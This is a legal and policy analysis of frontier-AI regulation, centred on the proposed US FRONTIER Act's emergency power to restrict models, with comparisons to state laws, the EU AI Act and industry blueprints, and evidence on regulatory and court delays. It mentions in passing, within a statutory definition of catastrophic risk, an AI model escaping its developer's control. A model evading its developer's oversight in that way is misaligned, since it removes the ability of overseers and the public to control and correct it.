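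Illinois's SB 315 appears to have become the third such law. In June, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that Illinois had passed a frontier safety bill. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counted three states with enacted laws. Amodei described SB 315 as a disclosure law like the other two.

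### The bills in Congress

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft to collect comments before introducing a bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft, titled the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), began with frontier models but also covered subjects such as workforce training and AI literacy. It already included private assessors, called independent verification organisations (Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*).

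The draft would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to ArcaMax. These included AB 2013, the California training-data law that xAI is challenging in court. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

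In July the sponsors turned the frontier provisions into a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). They introduced it as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The new bill cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and added a public register of large developers (LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*).

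The bill has moved slowly since then. On August 24, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee vote in September, and wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By September 17, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

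### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would have to publish a report with each new frontier model and report incidents. "Large" developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. "Very large" ones, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would need a licensed assessor as well.

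A developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on research but sold almost nothing would therefore not have to publish a framework. The definition of an affiliate (§2(2)) mentions only companies linked through an intermediary. Read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. The omission is probably a drafting mistake.

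A more serious flaw is that Section 3(f) lets the Commerce Department raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. Kaplan's disclosure about Claude models below the threshold suggests that officials may need to lower them. In other respects, the rule for updating thresholds protects developers well. Officials must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish their reasons, and a new threshold can't take effect for 180 days or apply to past obligations.

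### Licences for the assessors

Under section 5, an assessor reports at least every six months on whether a very large developer is controlling its risks adequately. "Adequately" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk (§2(1)), so the assessor also has to judge the benefits, and two competent assessors could easily reach different conclusions.

The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about the assessor's recommendations, and the assessor then has 7 days to say whether that is enough. The developer can't appeal the assessor's findings. The Commerce Department can order another assessment to check them (§5(h)), but the developer has no right to demand one. A negative report doesn't itself restrict a model, though the assessor must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

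The department licenses an assessor if it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for testing. Section 3(c) requires the department to revoke a licence for findings such as a misleading plan or obsolete methods. An assessor can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately controlled, but not if it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This encourages assessors to report every possible weakness, but the developer chooses its assessor and may prefer a lenient one.

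The bill provides no hearing or appeal for an assessor whose licence the department refuses or revokes. The Administrative Procedure Act would partly fill this gap. It usually requires an agency to give written notice and a chance to correct the problem before revoking a licence, and the assessor could then sue. A refused applicant would get only a brief explanation before going to court.

Revoking an assessor's license could also hurt the developer, which must retain a licensed assessor. Trahan's office (2026) puts the penalty for violations at up to $1 million a day. The bill gives the developer no say in the revocation and no extra time to find a replacement. A grace period of, for example, 60 days would give it that time.

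### The emergency power

Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute to the incident in one of a few ways, such as helping to build a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

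But section 2(13) defines an "imminent" risk as one that is "present or impending", so the harm itself does not have to be near. A model that might help someone release a pathogen in three years arguably poses a present risk today. The Secretary could then use the emergency power even when there is plenty of time for an ordinary procedure.

The bill is also unclear about what to compare a model with. In June, Anthropic argued that other models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 could. Under the bill, help with a weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available", which might exclude help that anyone can get from a rival's chatbot. But a separate exception for public information requires a source "other than a foundation model". A developer making Anthropic's argument could cite the first clause, and the government could cite the second in response.

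Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem. If there isn't time, the Secretary has to explain why in writing. The slowest route from a provisional order to a court looks like this:

| Day | What happens | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order | §8(d)(1) |
| 10 | The developer's last chance to request a hearing | §8(j)(1) |
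| 40 | The Secretary must have held the hearing and ruled | §8(j)(1) |
| 45 | The order lapses unless the Secretary has made it final | §8(e)(3) |
| 55 | If the developer sued on day 45, the court must have set a timetable | §8(k)(2) |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | §8(f)(2) |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer all the information it is based on. The bill makes no exception for classified evidence, though the government would probably insist on one. The Secretary can choose the hearing officer, so the review stays within the department. The Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the department has published relevant testing methods, so it can avoid this duty by publishing none.

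Section 8(k) bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary withdraws a provisional order or lets it lapse, no court may ever review it. The June controls lasted 18 days, so the Secretary could impose the same shutdown under this bill and lift it without defending it in court. The bill does allow claims that section 8 itself is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether it allows a developer to claim that a particular order punished it for its opinions, although courts are reluctant to read a statute as blocking constitutional claims.

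Once an order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the restriction stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. Anyone who violates an order risks fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations can bring ten years in prison.

### Would the bill have changed what happened in June?

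Anthropic would have been better off under the bill. Lutnick would have had to describe the danger, state what would end the order and explain any fix that could remove the risk (§8(c)). If Anthropic had applied to have the order lifted, he would have had 14 days to decide. He would also have had to send Congress a copy of the order within three days, though the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

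Section 8(l) would also have made it harder for him to use export controls instead. It makes section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any restriction imposed another way. The clause applies to any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so it might cover an informal request like the one that delayed GPT-5.6.

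Officials could try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, and the government could argue that this wasn't a claim of imminent catastrophe. The clause also protects only models above 10²⁶ operations. Section 8 couldn't be used against the developer of an efficient model below that threshold, but an export letter still could.

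The bill would override state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning safety disclosures, audits or incident reports (§9). Unlike the June draft, it sets no end date for the override. The override is probably meant for most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, although the states could argue that obligations older than the bill aren't new. It doesn't list emergency shutdown powers like the one California officials recommended in November, so if California created that power, a developer could face a state shutdown without any of the protections in section 8.

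### Four other designs

Anthropic suggests court enforcement, provisional emergency remedies and a closed list of violations in its June framework. It also suggests requiring the agency to treat models with equivalent capabilities alike, which developers could enforce through fast judicial review.

The principle of equal treatment would have supported Anthropic's argument in June about rival models. But a developer can prove unequal treatment only if it can see how the agency tested rival models, and much of that evidence may be confidential.

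The closed list would have helped it even more, because the agency can act on a danger only if the developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluator has found a significant risk. In June, the warning came from Amazon's researchers, and the government then consulted the National Security Agency. Neither was an independent evaluator under the framework, so the agency could not have acted on their findings alone. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this limit, since the agency would regulate it. Anthropic also warns that developers may look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that the agency could assign highly rated evaluators at random.

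The evaluator in OpenAI's blueprint couldn't block a release, so the developer would have no restriction to appeal, and everyone else would depend on the developer to act on a bad finding. This benefits OpenAI because it keeps control of its release dates.

ARI prefers government examiners and would bring in private assessors only once there are enough good ones. Under its proposal, a senior official could halt a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. For the June shutdown, that deadline would have been the following Monday evening. The court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. The order would stay in force while the court decided, but would lapse if the judge took too long.

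This is the clearest court deadline in any of the US texts. But ARI also proposes that when a developer and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should "halt further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved". ARI sets no deadline for this, so a regulator could stop a model for months without using the emergency power.

ARI has a stake in the politics, even though it doesn't sell AI models. Its president, former congressman Brad Carson, also helped start a political group that received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026.

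Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposed private certification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers that chose to join. A certified developer couldn't be sued when someone else misused its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government could revoke a certifier's licence for negligence, such as ignoring violations.

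Under Ball's proposal, a developer that disliked one certifier's rules could look for another, which would give it more freedom than an appeal would. But certifiers might then compete to be lenient, and injured people would lose some rights to sue without having any say in the standards. Ball was not an AI developer, but developers would gain valuable protection from lawsuits.

### The six questions applied

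OpenAI's plan is not in the table because its evaluator cannot restrict a model. SB 315 belongs with the other state disclosure laws.

| Law or proposal | What is covered? | How long can a restriction last? | Who keeps access? | How can the developer object? | What does the public learn? | Who else can challenge a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties need $500 million in revenue | No power to restrict | Everyone | Defend a lawsuit over a fine | Frameworks, model reports, yearly incident summaries | No special right |
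| RAISE Act | Much the same | No power to restrict | Everyone | Defend a lawsuit over a fine | Much the same | No special right |
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10²⁵, or by designation | No fixed limit | No criteria | Usually reply first, then go to court | A list of models with systemic risk | Other companies, if directly and individually affected |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10²⁶, in three tiers (§2) | 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods (§8) | The order decides; no criteria | Hearing, then court once the order is final (§8) | Redacted reports and final orders (§5, §8) | No right to a hearing |
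| Anthropic | Over 10²⁵, plus revenue or research spending | Until the developer fixes the violation; emergency remedies need a court | No criteria | In court, either before or after the remedy | Risk reports and evaluators' reviews | No stated right |
| ARI | Over 10²⁶, plus $100 million in yearly training costs | 72 hours, or longer if the government goes to court | No criteria | Fast court review | Frameworks, test results, risk reports | No stated right |
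| Ball | Developers that join | No power to restrict | Everyone | Choose another certifier | The certifiers' standards | Injured people can sue in serious cases |

### Should the government be able to block a model?

Amodei and ARI think disclosure is not enough. A fine comes too late if someone has already used a model to help attack a hospital. State fines are also too small to deter a leading company, although a lawsuit could damage its reputation and reveal embarrassing evidence.

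Critics such as the Center for American Progress worry more about favouritism by officials who have the power to block. The FRONTIER Act doesn't fully address this concern, because the Secretary, a political appointee, can issue an order without the agreement of the department's AI security chief (§8(b)(4)), choose who hears the objection and then make the order final.

Another objection is that regulation protects large companies, because they can afford lawyers and assessors. This is a strong argument against requiring every developer to have a licence. It applies less to the FRONTIER Act, which requires assessors only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, or to Anthropic's framework, which exempts small firms.

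Others would require disclosure and leave any penalties to the courts, as the states do. Testing methods are still immature, and a mistaken fine does far less damage than a mistaken shutdown. Disclosure also gives lawmakers the evidence they would need to design a stronger power later.

The weakness of this position is that the federal government has already stopped two models without a statute designed for that. If Congress creates no power to block models, officials can use export controls again, with no hearing and little court review. A defined power therefore looks better than none, provided it replaces the improvised ones. Of the US texts in the table, only the FRONTIER Act tries to replace them, and it would be much more convincing with ARI's 72-hour deadline for going to court.

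### Internal use, access and everyone else

Developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar rule (§4(g)), but both keep the summaries confidential. Anthropic's framework would require public risk reports to cover riskier internal models. However, it lets the agency act only on dangers from models "as deployed", so it doesn't clearly give anyone the power to stop internal use. The FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint both do. In the EU, the research exemption leaves room for dispute about internal use, as the investigation of OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer incidents shows.

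None of the laws or proposals that allow restrictions on a model sets criteria for who may keep using it. Section 8(a)(3) of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary limit an order to particular people or purposes, so a hospital could keep its access. But the hospital has no right to apply for an exemption, and the Secretary doesn't have to explain why a competing hospital got one.

Customers and other outsiders generally have few rights. The EU AI Act lets companies that build on a model complain to the Commission about its provider (Article 89), but that doesn't help them challenge a restriction the Commission has imposed. Under the FRONTIER Act, members of the public can report safety incidents, but officials don't have to review their reports. State attorneys general can sue developers over violations, which gives the public some protection if federal officials do nothing.

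Under section 8(d), an emergency order covers modified versions of the restricted model, including those adapted by other companies, and new models trained largely on its outputs. A startup that knows about the order and keeps working with the developer on one of these models could face the same penalties as the developer, but only the developer can request a hearing.

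## What the safeguards cost in time

An agency that has to publish criteria, hear objections and answer in court may be too slow for AI. The agency needs time to write its rules and decide each case, and a court needs time to review the decision. The agency may also act late or timidly because it fears a lawsuit. Only some of these delays leave a dangerous model in use. For instance, a two-year lawsuit doesn't delay a restriction that stays in force during the case.

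There have been too few orders against AI models to measure these delays directly. The best evidence comes from US rulemaking and EU competition law.

### Writing the rules

In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) argued that the once-simple process by which US agencies propose rules, invite comments and finalise them had become rigid. Judges had begun to demand detailed justifications, and presidents had added cost-benefit reviews. McGarity thought agencies now took years longer, abandoned proposals or looked for ways around the process. Lawyers call this the ossification thesis.

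In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) checked the thesis against 2,718 US Interior Department rules on subjects such as national parks and endangered species. They compared proposals from before 1976, when ossification had supposedly not set in, with those from 1976 to 1990.

| | Before 1976 | 1976 to 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Final within 200 days | About 80% | About 40% |
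| Final within a year | About 90% | About 65% |

The timings leave out proposals that the department withdrew. Rules took longer in the second period, but only 17 of them, under 1% of the total, took five years or more. Officials also explained themselves better. The National Park Service's final rules grew from an average of 849 words to 4,014. In one rule from 1959, officials wrote only that they had considered "all relevant matters presented".

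Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Yackees had studied the wrong rules and timed only part of the process. In his view, the ossification thesis concerns only the roughly 100 rules a year that are controversial and have large economic effects. Agencies also do much of their work before they publish a proposal, because courts reject final rules that the proposal didn't foreshadow. Pierce cited a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution, for which the agency took an average of 4 years to prepare a proposal and another 1.5 years to make it final.

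Pierce then applied the same ratio to the Interior Department and suggested that most of its rules really took six to eight years. This goes too far, since he also says that agencies can write uncontroversial rules quickly. But he is right that the Yackees' data reveal little about major rules, and in 2012 nobody had timed a large sample of them from start to finish. The Yackees acknowledge that they couldn't count proposals an agency never made because it expected trouble.

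Broader studies give the thesis little support. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that most could issue rules fairly quickly. Procedural requirements seemed to speed up some rules, though this effect might fade or reverse for older proposals. A review in the online law journal Jotwell describes a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took.

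A rule on frontier AI would probably be among the slow ones Pierce describes. The Interior Department's wildlife agency finished fewer than 60% of its endangered species rules within a year, but virtually all its other rules. Both kinds went through the same basic procedure, so disputed science and politics probably explain much of the difference, and AI rules involve plenty of both. Technical work can also take a long time. In 1991, US officials first asked what safety standards electric vehicles needed. They proposed one in 1998 and issued it in 2010, after extensive testing and consultation, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation*.

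Slow rulemaking delays an order against a particular model only if the agency can't act until the rule exists. Congress can avoid that delay by writing the first version of the criteria into the statute and letting the agency update them.

### Deciding a case

The European Commission took about four years on average to reach a formal decision after registering an antitrust case, and up to eight years in some cases, according to a *Special Report* by the European Court of Auditors. But it completed every merger review in the auditors' sample on time, although the legal limit for a first review is 25 working days.

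EU law sets deadlines for merger reviews but not for antitrust investigations. The Commission also had no concerns about 94% of the mergers notified to it between 2010 and 2017, and merging companies usually want a quick answer. Companies under antitrust investigation may prefer delay, and some repeatedly asked for extensions or answered requests for information four to eight months late. In the worst cases the delay reached a year and a half.

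Missing a deadline also has to have consequences. Many of the US endangered-species rules had a statutory deadline of one year, but officials often missed it, perhaps because little happened when they did. If the Commission misses a merger deadline, the companies can merge, so officials have a strong reason to meet it.

Short deadlines can make decisions less reliable. In complex mergers, the Commission struggled to check the companies' information, and other businesses sometimes couldn't answer its questions in time. An AI agency with 30 days to test a model might likewise have to rely on the developer's own results.

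The auditors don't calculate how much of the four years was spent hearing the companies' side. It was probably a fairly small part, because that stage took less than four months in the Broadcom case. Antitrust officials spend much of their time reconstructing what companies did years earlier, whereas AI testers can rerun a model, so a dispute about its abilities could move much faster. An investigation into what a developer knew before a security incident would be more like an antitrust case.

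Politics can also slow enforcement. Küsters found in *Making Enforcement Negotiable* that formal enforcement decisions under the EU's Digital Markets Act fell by 37% after President Trump's second inauguration, although overall activity rose by 18%. Küsters links this to pressure from the United States during trade negotiations. The timing doesn't prove that the pressure was the cause, but the Act's safeguards were already in place, so a change in procedure is an unlikely explanation.

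### Waiting for a court

Two European lawsuits show how much time in court can vary. In September 2023 the Commission designated ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as a "gatekeeper", a large digital company with extra duties under the Digital Markets Act. ByteDance sued in November and asked for an expedited procedure. The General Court of the European Union's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024) shows that the judges agreed on December 8 and held a hearing on April 29. They ruled against the company on July 17, 2024, eight months after it sued, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance (TikTok)* (2024).

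ByteDance had to comply while its case was pending. It asked the court to suspend the designation, but the court refused on February 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EU General Court ruling rejecting Bytedance (TikTok) application*. Gatekeepers get six months to prepare, so the company's duties began in March, four months before the judgment.

Zalando, an online fashion shop, waited much longer. The Commission designated it a "very large online platform" under the Digital Services Act on April 25, 2023, and the EU's General Court ruled against it on September 3, 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal*, 2025). Companies have a little over two months to challenge such a decision, so the lawsuit took about 26 months. The extra duties start four months after designation, so they had applied to Zalando for about two years when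 the court ruled.

The expedited procedure may not explain the whole difference. ByteDance accepted that it met the numerical thresholds for a gatekeeper but argued that it shouldn't count as one. Zalando disputed how to count users, and said it would appeal because the ruling left the counting method unclear, according to MLex's *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA* (2025). A threshold that both sides can calculate may therefore save time in court as well as before a case gets there.

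Even eight months is a long time for an AI model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, about five months later. This table compares that interval with the delays in other fields.

| Process | Length | Number of five-month intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling on whether to suspend ByteDance's designation | About 12 weeks | 0.6 |
| ByteDance's expedited case | 8 months | 1.6 |
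| Zalando's ordinary case | About 26 months | 5 |
| Average EU antitrust decision | About 4 years | 10 |
| Average rule in the EPA study | 5.5 years | 13 |

One interval at one company is only a rough guide, but the comparison would look much the same if the interval were eight months. Anthropic's two lawsuits over its supply-chain designation took about six months each, also longer than the actual interval. The June shutdown lasted 19 days, so it would have ended before a court working at the pace of the ByteDance case had decided whether to suspend it.

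### When the model has already been replaced

Suppose an agency restricts a model in June, the developer replaces it in November, and a court annuls the restriction the following February. The developer can sell the old model again, but few customers will want it. A US court might dismiss the case as moot without ruling on the restriction.

A late ruling is still useful if it settles a general question, such as whether the agency must compare a model with its rivals, but it will hardly matter if it finds only that testers misread two transcripts. A tribunal short of time could therefore decide the general question first.

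Late rulings are also more useful when the regulator has designated a company or service than when it has restricted one version of a model, because such a restriction can lose its importance within months. ByteDance's designation still covers TikTok however often engineers update the app, so the July judgment mattered as much as one in January would have. The same would be true of a decision that a developer is large enough to need yearly audits.

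An agency that loses in court could impose the same restriction on the developer's new model and force the developer to start its challenge again. A statute could require the agency to explain first why the court's objections don't apply. Developers could also evade a restriction by making a small change to the model and releasing it under a new name. To prevent this, an order could cover later versions until a test shows that they don't have the same weakness. That would also make the developer's lawsuit harder to dismiss as moot, because winning would lift the restriction on the newer versions too.

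### Fear of being sued

Fear of lawsuits is the hardest of the four delays to measure, because a rule that an agency never proposes leaves no record. The best-known example is car safety. Congress set up a federal programme in 1966, mainly to write safety standards for new vehicles. By the mid-1980s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs it, had largely stopped writing them and was recalling defective cars instead. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), argue that judges did much to cause this change. In their earlier research, cited by Yackee and Yackee, they found that NHTSA lost six of twelve lawsuits over rules, but only one over a recall.

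NHTSA's shift from rules to recalls may have made roads less safe, since Mashaw and Harfst found no evidence that recalls improve safety overall. The agency began writing more rules again around 2000, but it mostly required technology that manufacturers were already installing. The companies therefore had little reason to sue, and the rules achieved less.

The courts were one of several causes of the quiet period from about 1987 to 2002, which Mashaw and Harfst call "massively over-determined". White House officials delayed rules, NHTSA's new leaders had little enthusiasm for them, and a powerful congressional committee chairman blocked attempts to revive them. The law professor Cary Coglianese told a Senate committee in 2013 that the data didn't support claims of a slowdown in rules and a surge in recalls.

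The European Commission has also been cautious, and did not use its power to impose interim antitrust measures from when the current law took effect until October 2019. The *Special Report* explains that the Commission had to prove a danger of irreparable harm to competition and feared that a dispute over the interim measures would delay the main case. Officials may therefore leave an emergency power unused if the legal test is too demanding.

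McGarity's other concern was that agencies would switch to less open methods. The Yackees found no such switch at the Interior Department. Its main agencies issued no more regulations without public comment than before, and two issued far fewer. However, AI regulators already have less open methods. The Commerce Department used an export letter against Anthropic, and other officials delayed GPT-5.6 by asking OpenAI privately. Nobody has shown that they did this to avoid a lawsuit. But if Congress created a slow formal procedure and left these methods available, officials would have a good reason to keep using them.

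### Bagley's objection and the replies

Bagley (2019), in *The Procedure Fetish*, accepts that some procedures are useful but argues that lawyers overestimate how well they protect the public. Every requirement takes staff time, and delay gives opponents longer to lobby politicians or wait for a new government. Well-funded groups also make the most use of chances to object. In the study of 90 EPA rules that Pierce cited, industry submitted 81% of the comments and public interest groups 4%, and the EPA was more likely to weaken rules that attracted more comments. Before US agencies issued the Volcker Rule, which limits risky trading by banks, 93% of their outside contacts about it were with financial institutions and their representatives.

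Bagley also cites research finding that about one in three court challenges to US agencies succeeds on some ground. He thinks agencies respond by avoiding or softening actions that might lead to a lawsuit. According to an essay published by the Niskanen Center, his argument has influenced American liberals such as Ezra Klein and Jen Pahlka, who think excessive procedure stops governments from getting things done.

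Part of this criticism applies strongly to AI. A leading developer can afford excellent lawyers and its own experts, while the people a dangerous model might harm usually have no right to a hearing. But most of Bagley's evidence concerns general rules, which many groups try to influence. An order against one model singles out a company, and even a rich company can't correct a mistake in evidence it hasn't seen. Procedure can also protect existing rules. Bagley notes that during Trump's first term, courts repeatedly stopped agencies from suspending them without following the required steps.

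Kovacs (2019), in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, objects that Bagley asks which procedures the law should require, but not where to find the ones that bind agencies now. She looks to the text of the Administrative Procedure Act. An AI statute could likewise list the required steps, so that officials wouldn't have to guess what else a judge might demand.

Defenders of procedure also argue that it reduces errors. Between 2010 and 2019, the European Commission lost 5% to 28% of its competition cases in court each year, counting partial wins as wins. These losses don't give an overall error rate, because companies choose which decisions to challenge, and a decision with a legal flaw may still be right about the facts. When Britain narrowed telecoms appeals, the Competition Appeal Tribunal warned that closer review had exposed serious mistakes. This is evidence that reviewers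 catch errors, but it doesn't show how many a hearing before the decision would have prevented.

A second argument is that careful agencies will lose fewer cases and have to redo less work. This is plausible, but the figures don't compare careful decisions with hasty ones. Losing in court may also hinder agencies less than they fear. Jotwell describes Bill Jordan's study of 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back to agencies. Jordan concluded that judicial review "did not significantly impede agencies in the pursuit of their policy goals". If that is right, an agency shouldn't spend an extra year trying to make a rule immune from challenge.

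The evidence is weakest for the claim that companies comply more steadily with decisions they consider fair. Research on procedural justice supports it, but mostly for individuals. Aaron Nielson, a law professor, makes a separate economic argument that companies have more reason to make expensive investments to comply with a rule if the agency can't easily repeal it. For example, a developer might build a secure data centre if it expected the security rules to last ten years. Bagley replies that this applies only when companies have several ways to comply and the agency prefers the one that needs a large investment. Nobody has tested the fairness claim or Nielson's argument on AI developers.

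### The safeguards in order of delay

A safeguard delays an order only if the agency has to complete it before the order takes effect. This applies to AI regulation as it does to merger and poultry regulation, so a ranking of safeguards by delay should carry over from other fields better than the average durations do. The times below are estimates for an individual restriction.

| Safeguard | Likely delay | Reason |
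|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None | The agency writes them beforehand |
| Expiry date, or a hearing after the order | None | The restriction is already in force |
| Court review without suspension | None | ByteDance and Zalando had duties while they sued |
| Written reasons | Hours to a day or two | Officials should already know their reasons |
| Approval by a judge | Hours to days | A US judge can issue a temporary order the same day |
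| Notice and a written reply | Days to two weeks | The EU AI Act usually allows at least 10 working days |
| A full hearing before the order | Weeks to months | Both sides need to prepare evidence and witnesses |
| Automatic suspension on appeal | Months to years | The restriction has to wait for the court |

The safeguards at the top still take up staff time, which matters if the same few experts also test models. But publication itself takes little time, and even Bagley says that publishing rules in the US government's official journal "is not onerous". If part of the explanation is classified, the agency can immediately give the developer the parts it is allowed to see and publish a redacted version a few days later.

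A full hearing can take much longer. Pierce recalls that the Supreme Court once called the oral hearings that some agencies had to hold "nigh interminable". A strict deadline helps, such as the 30 days for hearings in US aviation appeals. Under the rule for emergency orders, even a month would be too long for the blackout model but might be acceptable for the fraud model.

Automatically suspending a restriction when a company sues would delay it most. If suing had suspended the EU designations, ByteDance's duties would have started four months later and Zalando's about two years later, even though both companies lost. Other companies would then have had a reason to bring weak cases and drag them out. Letting a judge decide whether to suspend each order avoids this, but ByteDance waited 12 weeks for that decision, which would be far too long for a frontier model.
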